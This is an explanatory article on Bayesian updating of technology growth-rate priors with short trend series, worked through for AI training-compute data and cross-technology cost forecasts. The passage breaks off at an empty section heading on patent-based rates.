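# Bayesian priors on technology growth rates and how recent trend data update them

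## Growth rates, doubling times and Bayesian updating

Forecasts about computing and artificial intelligence (AI) often depend mainly on a growth rate. To estimate when a certain amount of computing power will become affordable, or how much computation the largest AI models will use in 2030, a forecaster takes a recent value and extrapolates from it at an assumed rate. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the disagreement is about the rate. To choose one, a forecaster can usually draw on a general belief about how fast such things improve, which may rest on decades of experience, and on a data series for the quantity itself, which often covers only a few years. Bayesian statistics is a method for combining the two.

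Suppose a forecaster has long believed that computing power doubles every two years, the popular version of Moore's law. She then collects three years of data on the quantity she wants to forecast, and the fitted trend shows it doubling every six months. Over five years, the quantity would grow less than sixfold at the first rate and about a thousandfold at the second. Once she states how sure she is of each rate, Bayes' rule determines where between them her new estimate should fall.

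### Converting between doubling times and growth rates

The growth rate, g, is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a quantity. If a quantity goes from x₀ to x₁ in one year, then g = ln(x₁/x₀). When g is constant, the quantity after t years is x₀·e^(gt), and its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line with slope g. The doubling time T is the time at which e^(gT) equals 2, so

T = 0.693/g and g = 0.693/T.

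A doubling time of two years therefore corresponds to g = 0.35, and one of six months to g = 1.39. For a falling price, the same formula gives the halving time. The value of g differs from the percentage growth reported in headlines. For example, a quantity that doubles every year grows by 100% a year, but its g is 0.69.

Published figures come in several units. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives growth as a yearly multiple, as a doubling time and in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The growth rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, or 2.303 times the orders of magnitude per year.

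| Doubling time | Growth rate g | Multiple per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.15 |
| 1.7 years | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.17 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 6 months | 1.39 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 5.2 months | 1.61 | 5 | 0.70 |

Two of these rows are current estimates from Epoch AI. The 1.7-year row is for the performance per dollar of AI chips since 2023, and the 5.2-month row is for the computation used to train frontier language models since 2020.

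Logarithms have a further convenience: where quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Epoch AI puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, or g = 1.25. As an illustration, adding the 0.40 for chip performance per dollar gives 1.65, close to the 1.61 for training computation. (The periods differ, so the match is partly luck.)

AI forecasters rely mostly on three kinds of series. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, so it doubles when the same result takes half the computation.

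### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior is the forecaster's probability distribution for g before she uses the data series in question. "Every two years" gives only the centre of this distribution. She also has to choose its width, which is harder because few people with a belief about Moore's law have asked themselves how strongly they hold it. For example, a normal distribution with mean g₀ = 0.35 and standard deviation τ = 0.2 puts about two-thirds of the probability between 0.15 and 0.55, which corresponds to doubling times between about fifteen months and four and a half years.

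The likelihood is the probability of the observed series under each possible growth rate g, with the data held fixed. A series that quadruples every year would be very improbable if the true rate were 0.35 and the noise small, but quite probable if the true rate were 1.39. Likelihoods need not sum to one across the values of g, since only their relative sizes matter.

In practice, analysts often reduce the likelihood to two numbers, the fitted slope ĝ and its standard error s. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) uses the same summary, assuming a normally distributed, unbiased estimate with a known standard error, and defends this as common practice even though it may look too simple. A published interval is enough to calculate s. For example, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× per year for growth in training compute. The natural logarithms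 of 4 and 6 are 1.39 and 1.79, and a 90% interval spans 3.29 standard errors, so s is about 0.12.

Using Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every value of g and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. The resulting distribution for g is the posterior.

### The precision-weighted average

With a normal prior N(g₀, τ²) and a normal likelihood, the multiplication has a short answer. Each of the two curves is the exponential of a squared distance, so multiplying them means adding the exponents:

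(g − g₀)²/τ² + (g − ĝ)²/s².

This sum is again a quadratic in g, which makes the posterior normal too. The coefficient of g² is 1/τ² + 1/s². The inverse of a variance is its precision, so the precision of the posterior is the precision of the prior plus the precision of the data. The quadratic has its minimum at the posterior mean:

posterior mean = (1 − w)·g₀ + w·ĝ, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here w is the weight on the data. It approaches one as the prior widens and zero as the data get noisier. A prior is conjugate when the posterior has the same mathematical form, as with the normal prior here. Conjugate priors are convenient because the update can be calculated by hand.

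To illustrate, suppose the forecaster's prior has g₀ = 0.35 and τ = 0.2. Her three years of data give ĝ = 1.39, with s = 0.4 because the series is short and noisy. Then w = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2. The posterior mean is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.18. At the mean rate, the quantity doubles in about fifteen months. It would grow a thousandfold in about twenty years at her prior mean, five at the rate estimated from the data alone, and a little over twelve at the posterior mean.

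Other widths give very different answers from the same two growth rates:

| Prior width τ | Standard error s | Weight on data w | Posterior mean of g | Posterior standard deviation | Doubling time at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 15 months |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 9.6 months |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.18 | 0.36 | 7.0 months |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.18 | 0.09 | 7.0 months |

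The prior uncertainty τ and the data error s affect the posterior mean only through their ratio. Doubling τ therefore shifts the mean as much as halving s, but leaves the forecaster less certain of the result.

It is a mistake to average doubling times instead of growth rates. With a weight of 0.8 on a doubling time of two years and 0.2 on one of six months, averaging the doubling times gives about twenty months, while averaging the growth rates gives fifteen. The formula applies to the growth rate g because g is the slope that the forecaster fits.

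Breheny, in *Bayesian Modeling in Biostatistics*, writes the same average by treating the prior as a number of extra observations, its "effective prior sample size". For a growth rate, these observations are naturally counted in years, so a forecaster can also ask how many years of data it takes to outweigh her prior. She can estimate the prior itself with a hierarchical model, which treats each technology's growth rate as a draw from a population and also estimates that population's mean and spread. Gelman and Hill, in *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models*, describe a similar approach in which they fit a regression within each of many schools and then model the schools' parameters. The 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied in *How predictable is technological progress?* could serve as the population of technologies.

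### Why use a prior at all

A forecaster who reports only the fitted slope from a short series will often be wrong by more than its standard error suggests. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) fitted a line to the seven unusually large AI models in their data from late 2015 to the end of 2017. Training compute for these models doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 3.5. The fifteen large models that followed, up to early 2022, gave a doubling time of 8.7 months, with an interval of 5.4 to 14.6, which does not overlap the first. The standard error did not warn of this change because it measures only scatter around the line during the years in the sample.

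Even the scatter is hard to estimate from a few points. In *Using Bayes Theorem to Develop CERs*, a paper on cost forecasting, Smart (2023) points out that analysts turn to Bayes' theorem because they have little data, but then treat the variance as known when they have estimated it from a small sample. Smart recommends Student's t-distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal. A line fitted to four yearly points leaves two degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval for its slope extends 4.3 standard errors to each side under the t-distribution, compared with 1.96 under the normal.

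The way points are selected for a series can also bias its estimated growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues chose systems by criteria such as citations and historical importance, and relied on subjective judgment for models from 2020 onward. They expect that favouring notable models lengthened their estimated doubling times. They also caution against fitting trends only to record-setting models, since a few outliers are likely to dominate. Selection can affect which series get studied, too, because people write about trends that look steep, and some of that steepness will be noise. Adding more points chosen in the same way would shrink s without reducing the bias. A prior from outside the series can at least counteract some of it.

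A flat prior gives every growth rate equal probability and so puts all the weight on the data. This is a strong assumption, because it treats very large values as plausible. *The prior can generally only be understood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) illustrates the problem with a survey of about 3,000 people, in which the proportion of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents than among other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a flat prior, this result implies a 99.2% probability that beautiful parents are more likely to have girls. But the human sex ratio hardly varies, and the familiar differences between groups are around half a point. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point reduces the estimated difference to 0.2 points, and one with a standard deviation of a tenth of a point reduces it to 0.007.

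A prior that is flat in the growth rate g is far from flat in doubling time. Suppose the doubling time is between three months and four years. The chance that it exceeds two years is 53% if all doubling times in that range are equally likely, but 7% if all the corresponding growth rates are equally likely. Neither prior is neutral, and with three years of noisy data the choice between them would still affect the forecast.

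*Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026), a blog post by statisticians, says they have moved towards stronger priors, partly because the replication crisis taught them that the prior information on a problem is often about equal to the information from one experiment. In the formula, equal information means τ = s and w = 0.5. This is a rule of thumb from other sciences, and a short technology series may hold less information than a good experiment.

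### When the prior is wrong, or has already used the data

An informative prior is narrow enough to change the answer when data are few, so the main worry is that it may be centred on the wrong value. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) defines a prior-data conflict as a case where the data support values to which the prior gives little or no probability. The test is how surprising the data would have been beforehand. In the forecaster's case, the prior and the noise together imply a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45 for the fitted slope. Her slope was 1.04, or 2.3 standard deviations, above her prior mean. A gap at least that wide in either direction had a probability of about 2%, so she has some reason to doubt her prior.

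The normal formula does not account for this. Her posterior standard deviation would be 0.18 whether the slope were 1.39 or exactly 0.35, and the 95% interval, from 0.21 to 0.91, excludes the growth rate she observed. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) traces the problem to the thin tails of conjugate priors, which always produce a compromise, however badly prior and data disagree. The usual remedy is a prior with heavier tails. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) adds the sensible requirement that the replacement should give much the same answer as the thin-tailed prior when there is no conflict.

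A mixture is perhaps the easiest version to understand. The forecaster keeps her prior but assigns some probability to its being irrelevant to this technology, and uses a wide distribution for that case. For example, the probability might be 10%, and the wide distribution might have the same mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 1. After she sees the slope of 1.39 with s = 0.4, the 10% rises to 30%, and the doubling time at the posterior mean is eleven months, compared with fifteen under the plain normal prior. If better data had given the same slope with s = 0.2, the probability would have risen to 94% and the doubling time would have been about 6.3 months, compared with 9.6 under the plain normal prior. If the slope had been an unremarkable 0.45 with s = 0.4, the probability would have fallen to under 5%, and the result would have been close to that from the plain normal prior.

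The 10%, like the rest of the prior, has to be chosen before seeing the data. This is difficult because a forecaster writing a prior for training compute today, for example, already knows that compute has grown quickly. If she lets that knowledge shift her prior and then updates on the same series, she counts the evidence twice. In the worked example, updating again on the same three years of data would shorten the estimated doubling time from fifteen months to twelve and narrow the posterior, without any new information. The best safeguard is a prior from sources that end before the series begins. If there are no such sources, she can at least check how much her forecast changes under a prior that someone might have written before the series began.

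## Training compute and the years of data needed to outweigh a prior

A forecaster can base her prior for training compute on data from before the modern series begins. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to 19 machine-learning systems from 1952 to 2010 and found that compute doubled every 21 months, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months. This is close to Moore's law, so a forecaster in 2010 could reasonably have expected a doubling every two years. Since 2010, training compute has doubled about every five to six months. How soon she should have changed her mind depends on how confident she was in her prior and on the kind of noise in the series.

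### Growth since 2010

Epoch AI fitted trends to 333 estimates of training compute for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. It defined frontier models as those whose training runs were among the ten largest to date when they were released. The first four rows of the table are from that analysis. The last row shows the newest figure, from a dashboard Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026, with Epoch AI's 90% interval for the same trend. The growth rates g and standard errors s were converted using the method in the previous section.

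| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | g | s | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7 to 4.6) | 1.41 | 0.07 | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) | 1.67 | 0.05 | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) | 1.44 | 0.09 | 5.8 months |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× (1.5 to 11.8) | 1.48 | 0.63 | 5.6 months |
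| Five largest language models | Since 2020 | 5× (4 to 6) | 1.61 | 0.12 | 5.2 months |

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate trend to 47 frontier models from September 2010 to August 2024, all with figures that Epoch AI rates as "Confident". The estimated doubling time is 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5. In the units used here, g is 1.57 and s is 0.03. The calculations below use this g as the observed slope.

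These intervals are narrow, but they leave out uncertainty about which models to include. Epoch AI would have found growth of 3.7× a year instead of 5.3× under an earlier definition of the frontier, which selected models that were unusually large for their time. The difference in g is 0.36, about seven times the standard error of the frontier trend. Using anywhere from five to twenty top models instead of ten hardly changes the result. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through twelve representative models, from the 2012 image classifier AlexNet to estimated runs in 2026, and gets 3.5× a year, or a doubling every 6.6 months.

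### A Moore's-law prior

Suppose the forecaster's prior is normal with g₀ = 0.35 and τ = 0.3. This prior puts about two-thirds of the probability on doubling times between 13 months and 14 years, and 12% on training compute shrinking. Her τ is much larger than the pre-2010 trend's standard error of about 0.05 because it has to cover both uncertainty about the old growth rate and the possibility that the average in the new period could be quite different.

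Even so, the observed 1.57 lies four prior standard deviations above g₀, a severe prior-data conflict that might well lead her to abandon the prior. The normal formula is still useful for calculating how the weight on the data grows with the length of the series, because that weight does not depend on the size of the disagreement.

### If each year's shock is permanent

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of training compute, y, changes each year by the growth rate plus a shock:

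y(t) = y(t − 1) + g + n(t), where n(t) has mean zero and standard deviation K.

Nothing pulls the series back afterwards. If a company builds an unusually large data centre one year, for instance, the next year's growth starts from the higher level. Let T now stand for the number of years of data. The natural estimate of g is the average yearly change, and when the forecaster adds up the changes, everything between the first and last points cancels:

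ĝ = [y(T) − y(0)]/T.

The estimate contains the average of T independent shocks, so its variance is s² = K²/T. Putting this into the formula for the weight on the data gives

w = τ²/(τ² + K²/T) = T/(T + K²/τ²).

The prior therefore carries as much weight as K²/τ² years of data, called the prior-equivalent years. For the data to get 90% of the weight, they must count nine times as much as the prior, so T must be nine times the prior-equivalent years.

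For example, take K = 0.4, close to the 0.38 that Farmer and Lafond estimated for the price of computer memory chips, and τ = 0.3. The prior is then worth 0.16/0.09 = 1.8 years of data, so the data get half the weight after 1.8 years and 90% after 16.

Measuring more often would not reduce the number of years needed. Monthly data contain twelve times as many changes as yearly data, but the changes still add up to the difference between the endpoints. The extra data improve the estimate of K but not of g. Financial economists have the same problem estimating the average return on shares, and usually cite Merton's *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (1980) for it. Their only remedy is a longer history, which may be less relevant to the present. For training compute, including data from before 2010 would add decades of much slower growth.

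### If points scatter around a fixed line

A trend-stationary model assumes instead that each AI model's training compute deviates from a fixed line, y = a + gt, by an independent amount with standard deviation σ. An unusually large model this year then doesn't help predict how far the next one will be from the line. The points between the first and last now help estimate g, because each is an independent measurement of the same line.

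For a line fitted by least squares, the variance of the slope is σ² divided by the sum of squared distances of the dates from their average. With m evenly spaced points a year there are mT points. Their average squared distance from the middle of the period is about T²/12, so the sum is about mT³/12 and

s² ≈ 12σ²/(mT³).

One factor of T comes from having more points and the other two from spreading them over a longer period. The prior and the data have equal weight when s² = τ², which happens after

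T = (12σ²/(mτ²))^(1/3) years.

The data reach 90% of the weight in only 2.1 times the crossover time (the cube root of nine). For example, if σ = 0.7, m = 5 and τ is still 0.3, the crossover comes after (5.88/0.45)^(1/3) = 2.4 years, and the data have 90% of the weight after 4.9 years.

The two models agree fairly well on when the data overtake this prior, but disagree by more than a decade on when the prior stops mattering. They also respond very differently to a more confident forecaster:

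| Prior width τ | Permanent shocks: half the weight | Permanent shocks: 90% | Fixed line: half the weight | Fixed line: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 years | 144 years | 4.9 years | 10 years |
| 0.2 | 4 years | 36 years | 3.1 years | 6.4 years |
| 0.3 | 1.8 years | 16 years | 2.4 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.6 | 0.4 years | 4 years | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |

Under the random walk, halving τ quadruples the number of years of data needed. If shocks are permanent and the forecaster starts with τ = 0.1, no existing series on AI is long enough to give the data 90% of the weight.

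### The estimate after two years and after fourteen

The next table illustrates what the forecaster would conclude if the fitted slope were 1.57 after two years of data and also after fourteen. The final column extrapolates to a training run of 10³⁰ operations, starting from the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and it had the largest training run in Epoch AI's list of notable models up to September 2025.

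| Noise model | Years of data | s | Weight on data | Posterior mean of g | Doubling time at the mean | Run of 10³⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0 | – | 0 | 0.35 | 24 months | 2047 |
| Permanent shocks | 2 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 8.4 months | early 2033 |
| Fixed line | 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 10.2 months | late 2034 |
| Permanent shocks | 14 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1.43 | 5.8 months | late 2030 |
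| Fixed line | 14 | 0.02 | 0.995 | 1.56 | 5.3 months | mid-2030 |

Two years of data would have made the forecast date more than a decade earlier. With fourteen years of data, the choice of noise model moves the central date by only about five months.

The choice between a random walk and a fixed line matters more for the uncertainty around the forecast. Farmer and Lafond point out that under the random walk, errors would grow with the forecast horizon even if the forecaster knew g exactly, because future shocks also accumulate. With fourteen years of data, the random walk's 95% range for a forecast five years ahead extends from the central estimate divided by about 7.5 to the central estimate multiplied by about 7.5. Ten years ahead, the factor is 24. With a fixed line, the factor is 4.3 at five years and 4.7 at ten.

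The same formula works for published intervals. The estimate of growth since February 2022 in the first table has s = 0.63, so it gets a weight of only 19% against the Moore's-law prior. A forecaster who updated that prior on only those 27 months of data would have estimated a doubling time of 15 months. But forecasters already had Epoch AI's estimate of 4.4× a year for 2010 to 2022, and anyone who used it as the prior would have learned almost nothing from the new data.

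### When the size of the noise is unknown

The analysis so far assumes that K is known, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate it from the same few years of data. The conjugate prior for this problem is the normal-inverse-gamma. It gives K² an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive quantities, with parameters a and b. Given K², the growth rate g is normal with mean g₀ and variance K²/κ. This variance replaces τ², so κ is the number of prior-equivalent years.

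Let S be the sum of squared differences between the T yearly changes and their average ĝ. The update is then

κ′ = κ + T

g′ = (κg₀ + Tĝ)/(κ + T)

a′ = a + T/2

b′ = b + S/2 + κT(ĝ − g₀)²/(2(κ + T)).

The posterior for g is a Student's t-distribution centred on g′, with 2a′ degrees of freedom and scale √(b′/(a′κ′)).

The posterior is centred on the same weighted average as before, but its width now depends on the observed slope. The last term of b′ grows with the square of the gap between that slope and the prior mean, so a larger gap raises the estimate of the noise and widens the posterior. This does not happen when K is known.

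For example, with κ = 1.78, a = 2 and b = 0.32, the prior's best guess for K is 0.4, held about as firmly as if it came from four years of data. Two years of data with an average change of 1.57 and a sample standard deviation of 0.4 then give a 95% interval for the doubling time of 4.7 to 36 months, compared with 5.9 to 14 months if K were known to be 0.4. Nearly two-thirds of b′ after those two years comes from the gap between prior and data. After fourteen years the intervals are much closer, at 4.9 to 7.2 months with K unknown and 5.1 to 6.7 months with K known.

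Farmer and Lafond give the corresponding result without a prior. Dividing forecast errors by the estimated noise instead of the true noise raises their mean square by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes in the sample. The factor is 2 for five changes and 1.2 for fifteen. If the trend is a fixed line, the forecaster can estimate the noise sooner, because each model adds a data point and she would have ten models after two years.

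This prior is convenient, but it ties the width of the belief about g to the noise. If the data turn out noisier than expected, the prior widens in proportion and its weight does not change. A forecaster whose τ does not depend on K should instead give noisy data less weight. She would have to calculate the posterior numerically, which is not difficult with only two unknowns.

### Growth rate, doubling time or logarithm

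The normal prior on g was a choice. Many people think in terms of the doubling time, D = 0.693/g, and might prefer to state a prior as "about two years". A small range of g corresponds to a range of D that is 0.693/g² times as wide, so a prior that is flat in g has a density proportional to 1/D² in D and favours short doubling times. A prior that is flat in D has a density proportional to 1/g² in g and favours slow growth. A prior that is flat in the logarithm of g is also flat in the logarithm of D, because the two logarithms differ only by a sign and a constant.

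In the previous section's example, the chance of a doubling time above two years was 53% under a prior flat in D and 7% under a prior flat in g. Under a prior flat in the logarithm, it is 25%. These differences shrink quickly once there are data. With two years of data, a slope of 1.57 and permanent shocks, the most probable growth rate corresponds to a doubling time of 5.3 months under the prior flat in g, 5.5 months under the prior flat in the logarithm and 5.7 months under the prior flat in D.

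Informative priors differ more. The three priors below are each centred on a doubling time of about two years, with widths chosen so that the priors roughly agree near that value. The calculations are again illustrative and use the random walk with K = 0.4.

| Prior | Prior chance of doubling in 5.3 months or less | Doubling time at the posterior mean of g, 2 years of data | The same, 14 years of data |
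|---|---|---|---|
| Normal on g: mean 0.35, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.002% | 8.4 months | 5.8 months |
| Lognormal on g: median 0.35, standard deviation of ln g 0.86 | 4% | 5.9 months | 5.4 months |
| Normal on doubling time: mean 2 years, standard deviation 1.7 years | 6% | 5.8 months | 5.4 months |

A forecaster could describe all three priors as "about two years, but I'm not sure". Yet the growth that occurred was a one-in-40,000 event under the first and fairly unremarkable under the other two. After two years of data, replacing the normal prior on g with the lognormal would bring the 10³⁰ forecast forward from early 2033 to late 2030.

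The normal prior on doubling time has strange tails. It gives a 12% chance to negative doubling times, which mean shrinkage, and about a 1% chance to doubling at least once a month, which means growth of about 4,000× a year or more. The lognormal seems the most sensible of the three priors for training compute. It makes growth twice as fast as expected and half as fast equally likely, and it gives the same answer whether it is expressed in growth rates or doubling times. It does rule out shrinkage, which would be a serious fault for a technology whose costs might rise.

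### Which noise model fits frontier compute

Some of the scatter in training compute is temporary because it comes from measurement. Developers often do not publish the figure, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how its researchers reconstruct it from the hardware and training time, the model and data size, or even benchmark scores. They rate an estimate "Confident" if they think it has a 90% probability of being within a factor of 3 of the true value. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative", the rating they give GPT-4. A factor of 3 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.67 in natural logarithms, which alone nearly accounts for the σ of 0.7 used above. The interval in the fit by O'Neill and colleagues implies a scatter of about 0.8. For the wider set of frontier models in Epoch AI's analysis, the cross-validation errors suggest a scatter of about 1.7, which would delay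 the fixed-line crossover from 2.4 to 4.3 years.

Measurement errors distort a growth estimate most when a forecaster relies on two endpoints. Sevilla and colleagues describe two earlier estimates that seem incompatible. Amodei and Hernandez found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, while Lyzhov, who added seven later models, found a doubling time of more than two years from 2018 to 2020. Lyzhov noted that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Epoch AI later listed AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, almost 500 times fewer than GPT-3. If the later figure is right, most of the apparent slowdown came from one bad estimate.

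The same list allows a rough test of the two noise models. Take the largest training run to date at the end of each year from 2010 to 2024, and in September 2025. This record rose from 5.4 × 10¹⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, averaging 1.53 a year in natural logarithms. The growth was very uneven, with no change in 2011, 2017 or 2024 and a more than hundredfold rise in 2014. The yearly changes have a standard deviation of 1.4, far above the K of 0.4 assumed earlier. If shocks of that size were permanent, the Moore's-law prior would carry as much weight as 23 years of data.

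Most of the yearly shocks do not seem to be permanent. The correlation between one year's change and the next is −0.52 in this series, close to the −0.5 expected from independent scatter around a line and far from the zero expected from a random walk. Growth over longer periods is also steadier than a random walk would produce. The record rose about 7,000-fold from 2010 to 2015, 800-fold over the next five years and 1,600-fold over the five after that. The natural logarithms of these three numbers have a standard deviation of 1.1, compared with the 3.2 expected if every yearly shock lasted. Even if all of that variation were permanent, it would imply a K of only about 0.5. Fifteen yearly changes and three five-year periods are weak evidence, but they make K = 0.4 look reasonable for the permanent part of the noise.

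Looking only at record-setting models produces some of this pattern. A record cannot fall, and one exceptionally large model makes the next record harder to set, so a pause tends to follow a jump even if developers' available computing power follows a random walk. Choosing the ten largest models has a milder version of this effect, because it removes every model below a rising threshold and leaves the remaining points closer to a line. The R² of 0.98 in the fit by O'Neill and colleagues is therefore poor evidence of a fixed line.

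There is also direct evidence against one. When Epoch AI allowed the slope for frontier models to change once, the fit improved enough to justify the extra parameters in all 1,000 resamples of the data, with or without the two AlphaGo systems. The preferred version has growth slowing to 4.2× a year around 2018. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early researchers had far more computing power within reach than they were using, and could catch up quickly until training runs began to need large dedicated clusters. A changed slope is a departure that lasts, and the fixed-line formula leaves no room for it. Its standard error of 0.02 after fourteen years is much too small. (For notable models as a whole, Epoch AI found no reliable evidence of a break.)

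A model with both kinds of noise seems closest to the truth. If the underlying level follows a random walk with K = 0.4 and each published figure misses it by an independent error with σ = 0.7, an estimate from the two endpoints has s² = K²/T + 2σ²/T². The data then have more weight than the prior after 4.3 years and 90% of the weight after 21. Using the intermediate points well would shorten both periods, but to no less than 3.1 and 16 years. Temporary noise therefore delays the point at which the data outweigh the prior, but the time they take to reach 90% still depends mainly on permanent shocks. This agrees with the evidence for random walks in the costs of other technologies, though it doesn't show whether the growth rate will revert to an older value.

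This analysis assumes that the largest training runs are the right thing to measure. Epoch AI's data include only publicly known, notable models, and many of these have no compute figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models for 2023, of which 44 have a compute figure. The largest model is also not always the best. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That implies a growth rate below 0.44, or a doubling time of more than 19 months, which is fairly close to the Moore's-law prior. Developers had found that they could gain more from post-training, the training that follows a model's main run, than from a larger main run. Epoch AI expected compute growth to pick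 up again as post-training itself became expensive.

The Moore's-law prior would have improved forecasts of the compute used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Using only data from before GPT-3's release in May 2020, Epoch AI found that frontier compute had grown 6.9× a year, with a 90% interval of 5.9 to 8.0. As an illustration, extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives 7 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ for Gemini Ultra that December. Epoch AI estimates that the models actually used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, so these forecasts would have been too high by factors of more than three and five. A forecaster who combined ten years of data with the prior, treating shocks as permanent, would have lowered her estimate of growth to 5.4× a year, and her forecasts would have been too high by factors of 1.7 and 2.4. The prior helped because growth happened to slow down, and it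 would have made her forecasts worse if growth had sped up.

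## A prior drawn from the improvement rates of many technologies

The width of the Moore's-law prior, τ = 0.3, was a judgment. A forecaster can instead base her prior on data from many technologies, using their average improvement rate as its centre and the spread of their rates as its width.

### Measured rates for 66 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected 66 series of yearly costs or prices, covering chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 that were falling significantly at the 10% level. For a cost, g is the average yearly fall in its natural logarithm. Among the 53 series, g ranges from about 0.01 for carbon black, a pigment and rubber filler, to 0.84 for DNA sequencing, with a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A few fast technologies pull up the mean. The median is only 0.07, a rate at which costs halve in about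 ten years.

Dropping the other 13 series biases this population upward. The dropped series include crude oil, which became slightly more expensive, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year. With all 66 series, the mean falls to about 0.09. The significance test also favours steady series over noisy ones. Brazilian ethanol became about 5% cheaper a year over 25 years but failed the test because its price fluctuated so much. Sorbitol, a sweetener, passed after becoming 3% cheaper a year over eight years.

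Whether the bias matters depends on what the forecaster already knows. If she has reason to think a technology is improving, apart from the series she is about to analyse, the 53 may be the better comparison. If that series is her only reason, choosing the 53 uses some of the evidence twice.

### How well five-year trends forecast costs

Farmer and Lafond used the 53 series mainly to measure forecast errors. For each technology, they pretended to be at some past date, estimated g from the five most recent yearly changes, and extrapolated to every later year in the series. This procedure, called hindcasting, produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

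Their model is the random walk with drift. If the forecaster estimates g from m yearly changes and forecasts h years ahead, her error has two parts. The h future shocks accumulate, adding K²h to the variance. Her estimate ĝ also has variance K²/m, and extrapolating it for h years multiplies the error by h, adding K²h²/m. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

K²(h + h²/m).

Error in the estimated growth rate and random future changes contribute equally to the forecast variance when the horizon is as long as the data window. With five yearly changes and a horizon of 20 years, the error in the growth rate accounts for 80% of the variance, so a prior could improve the forecast a lot.

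In practice, the forecaster has to estimate K too. Farmer and Lafond showed that if she divides the error by her estimate of K and by √(h + h²/m), the result follows Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The same distribution applies to milk and transistors, and to one-year and 20-year forecasts, so they could pool errors from many short series that would have been almost useless individually.

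The pooled errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They let each yearly change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and θ = 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all horizons. Estimates of θ from individual series are lower, averaging 0.27 with eight outliers removed. Farmer and Lafond could not tell whether the model is correctly specified, because θ probably varies between technologies and the series are too short to measure it for each one.

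Longer windows reduced the forecast errors, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window tested in detail. This is expected if each technology's growth rate is stable. For horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, but few series were long enough to test this.

Farmer and Lafond estimated each technology's growth rate from its own data. To forecast the price of solar modules, for example, they used only solar data for g and K, and took only θ from the other technologies. A forecaster who also draws her prior for g from the other technologies pools more than they did.

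A forecaster might also ask whether production predicts costs better than time does. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant proportion each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), which used 51 technologies, found that Wright's law was only slightly better than a simple time trend, even though its forecasts used the true future production.

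Their explanation is that cumulative production usually grows so smoothly that its effect on cost is hard to distinguish from the effect of time. If cumulative production grows at rate r and each 1% increase lowers cost by b%, cost falls at rate g = b × r. For solar modules, b is 0.38 and r is 0.32, so g is 0.12. A forecaster who expects production to grow much faster or slower than before could therefore put her prior on b instead of g.

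### Rates predicted from patents

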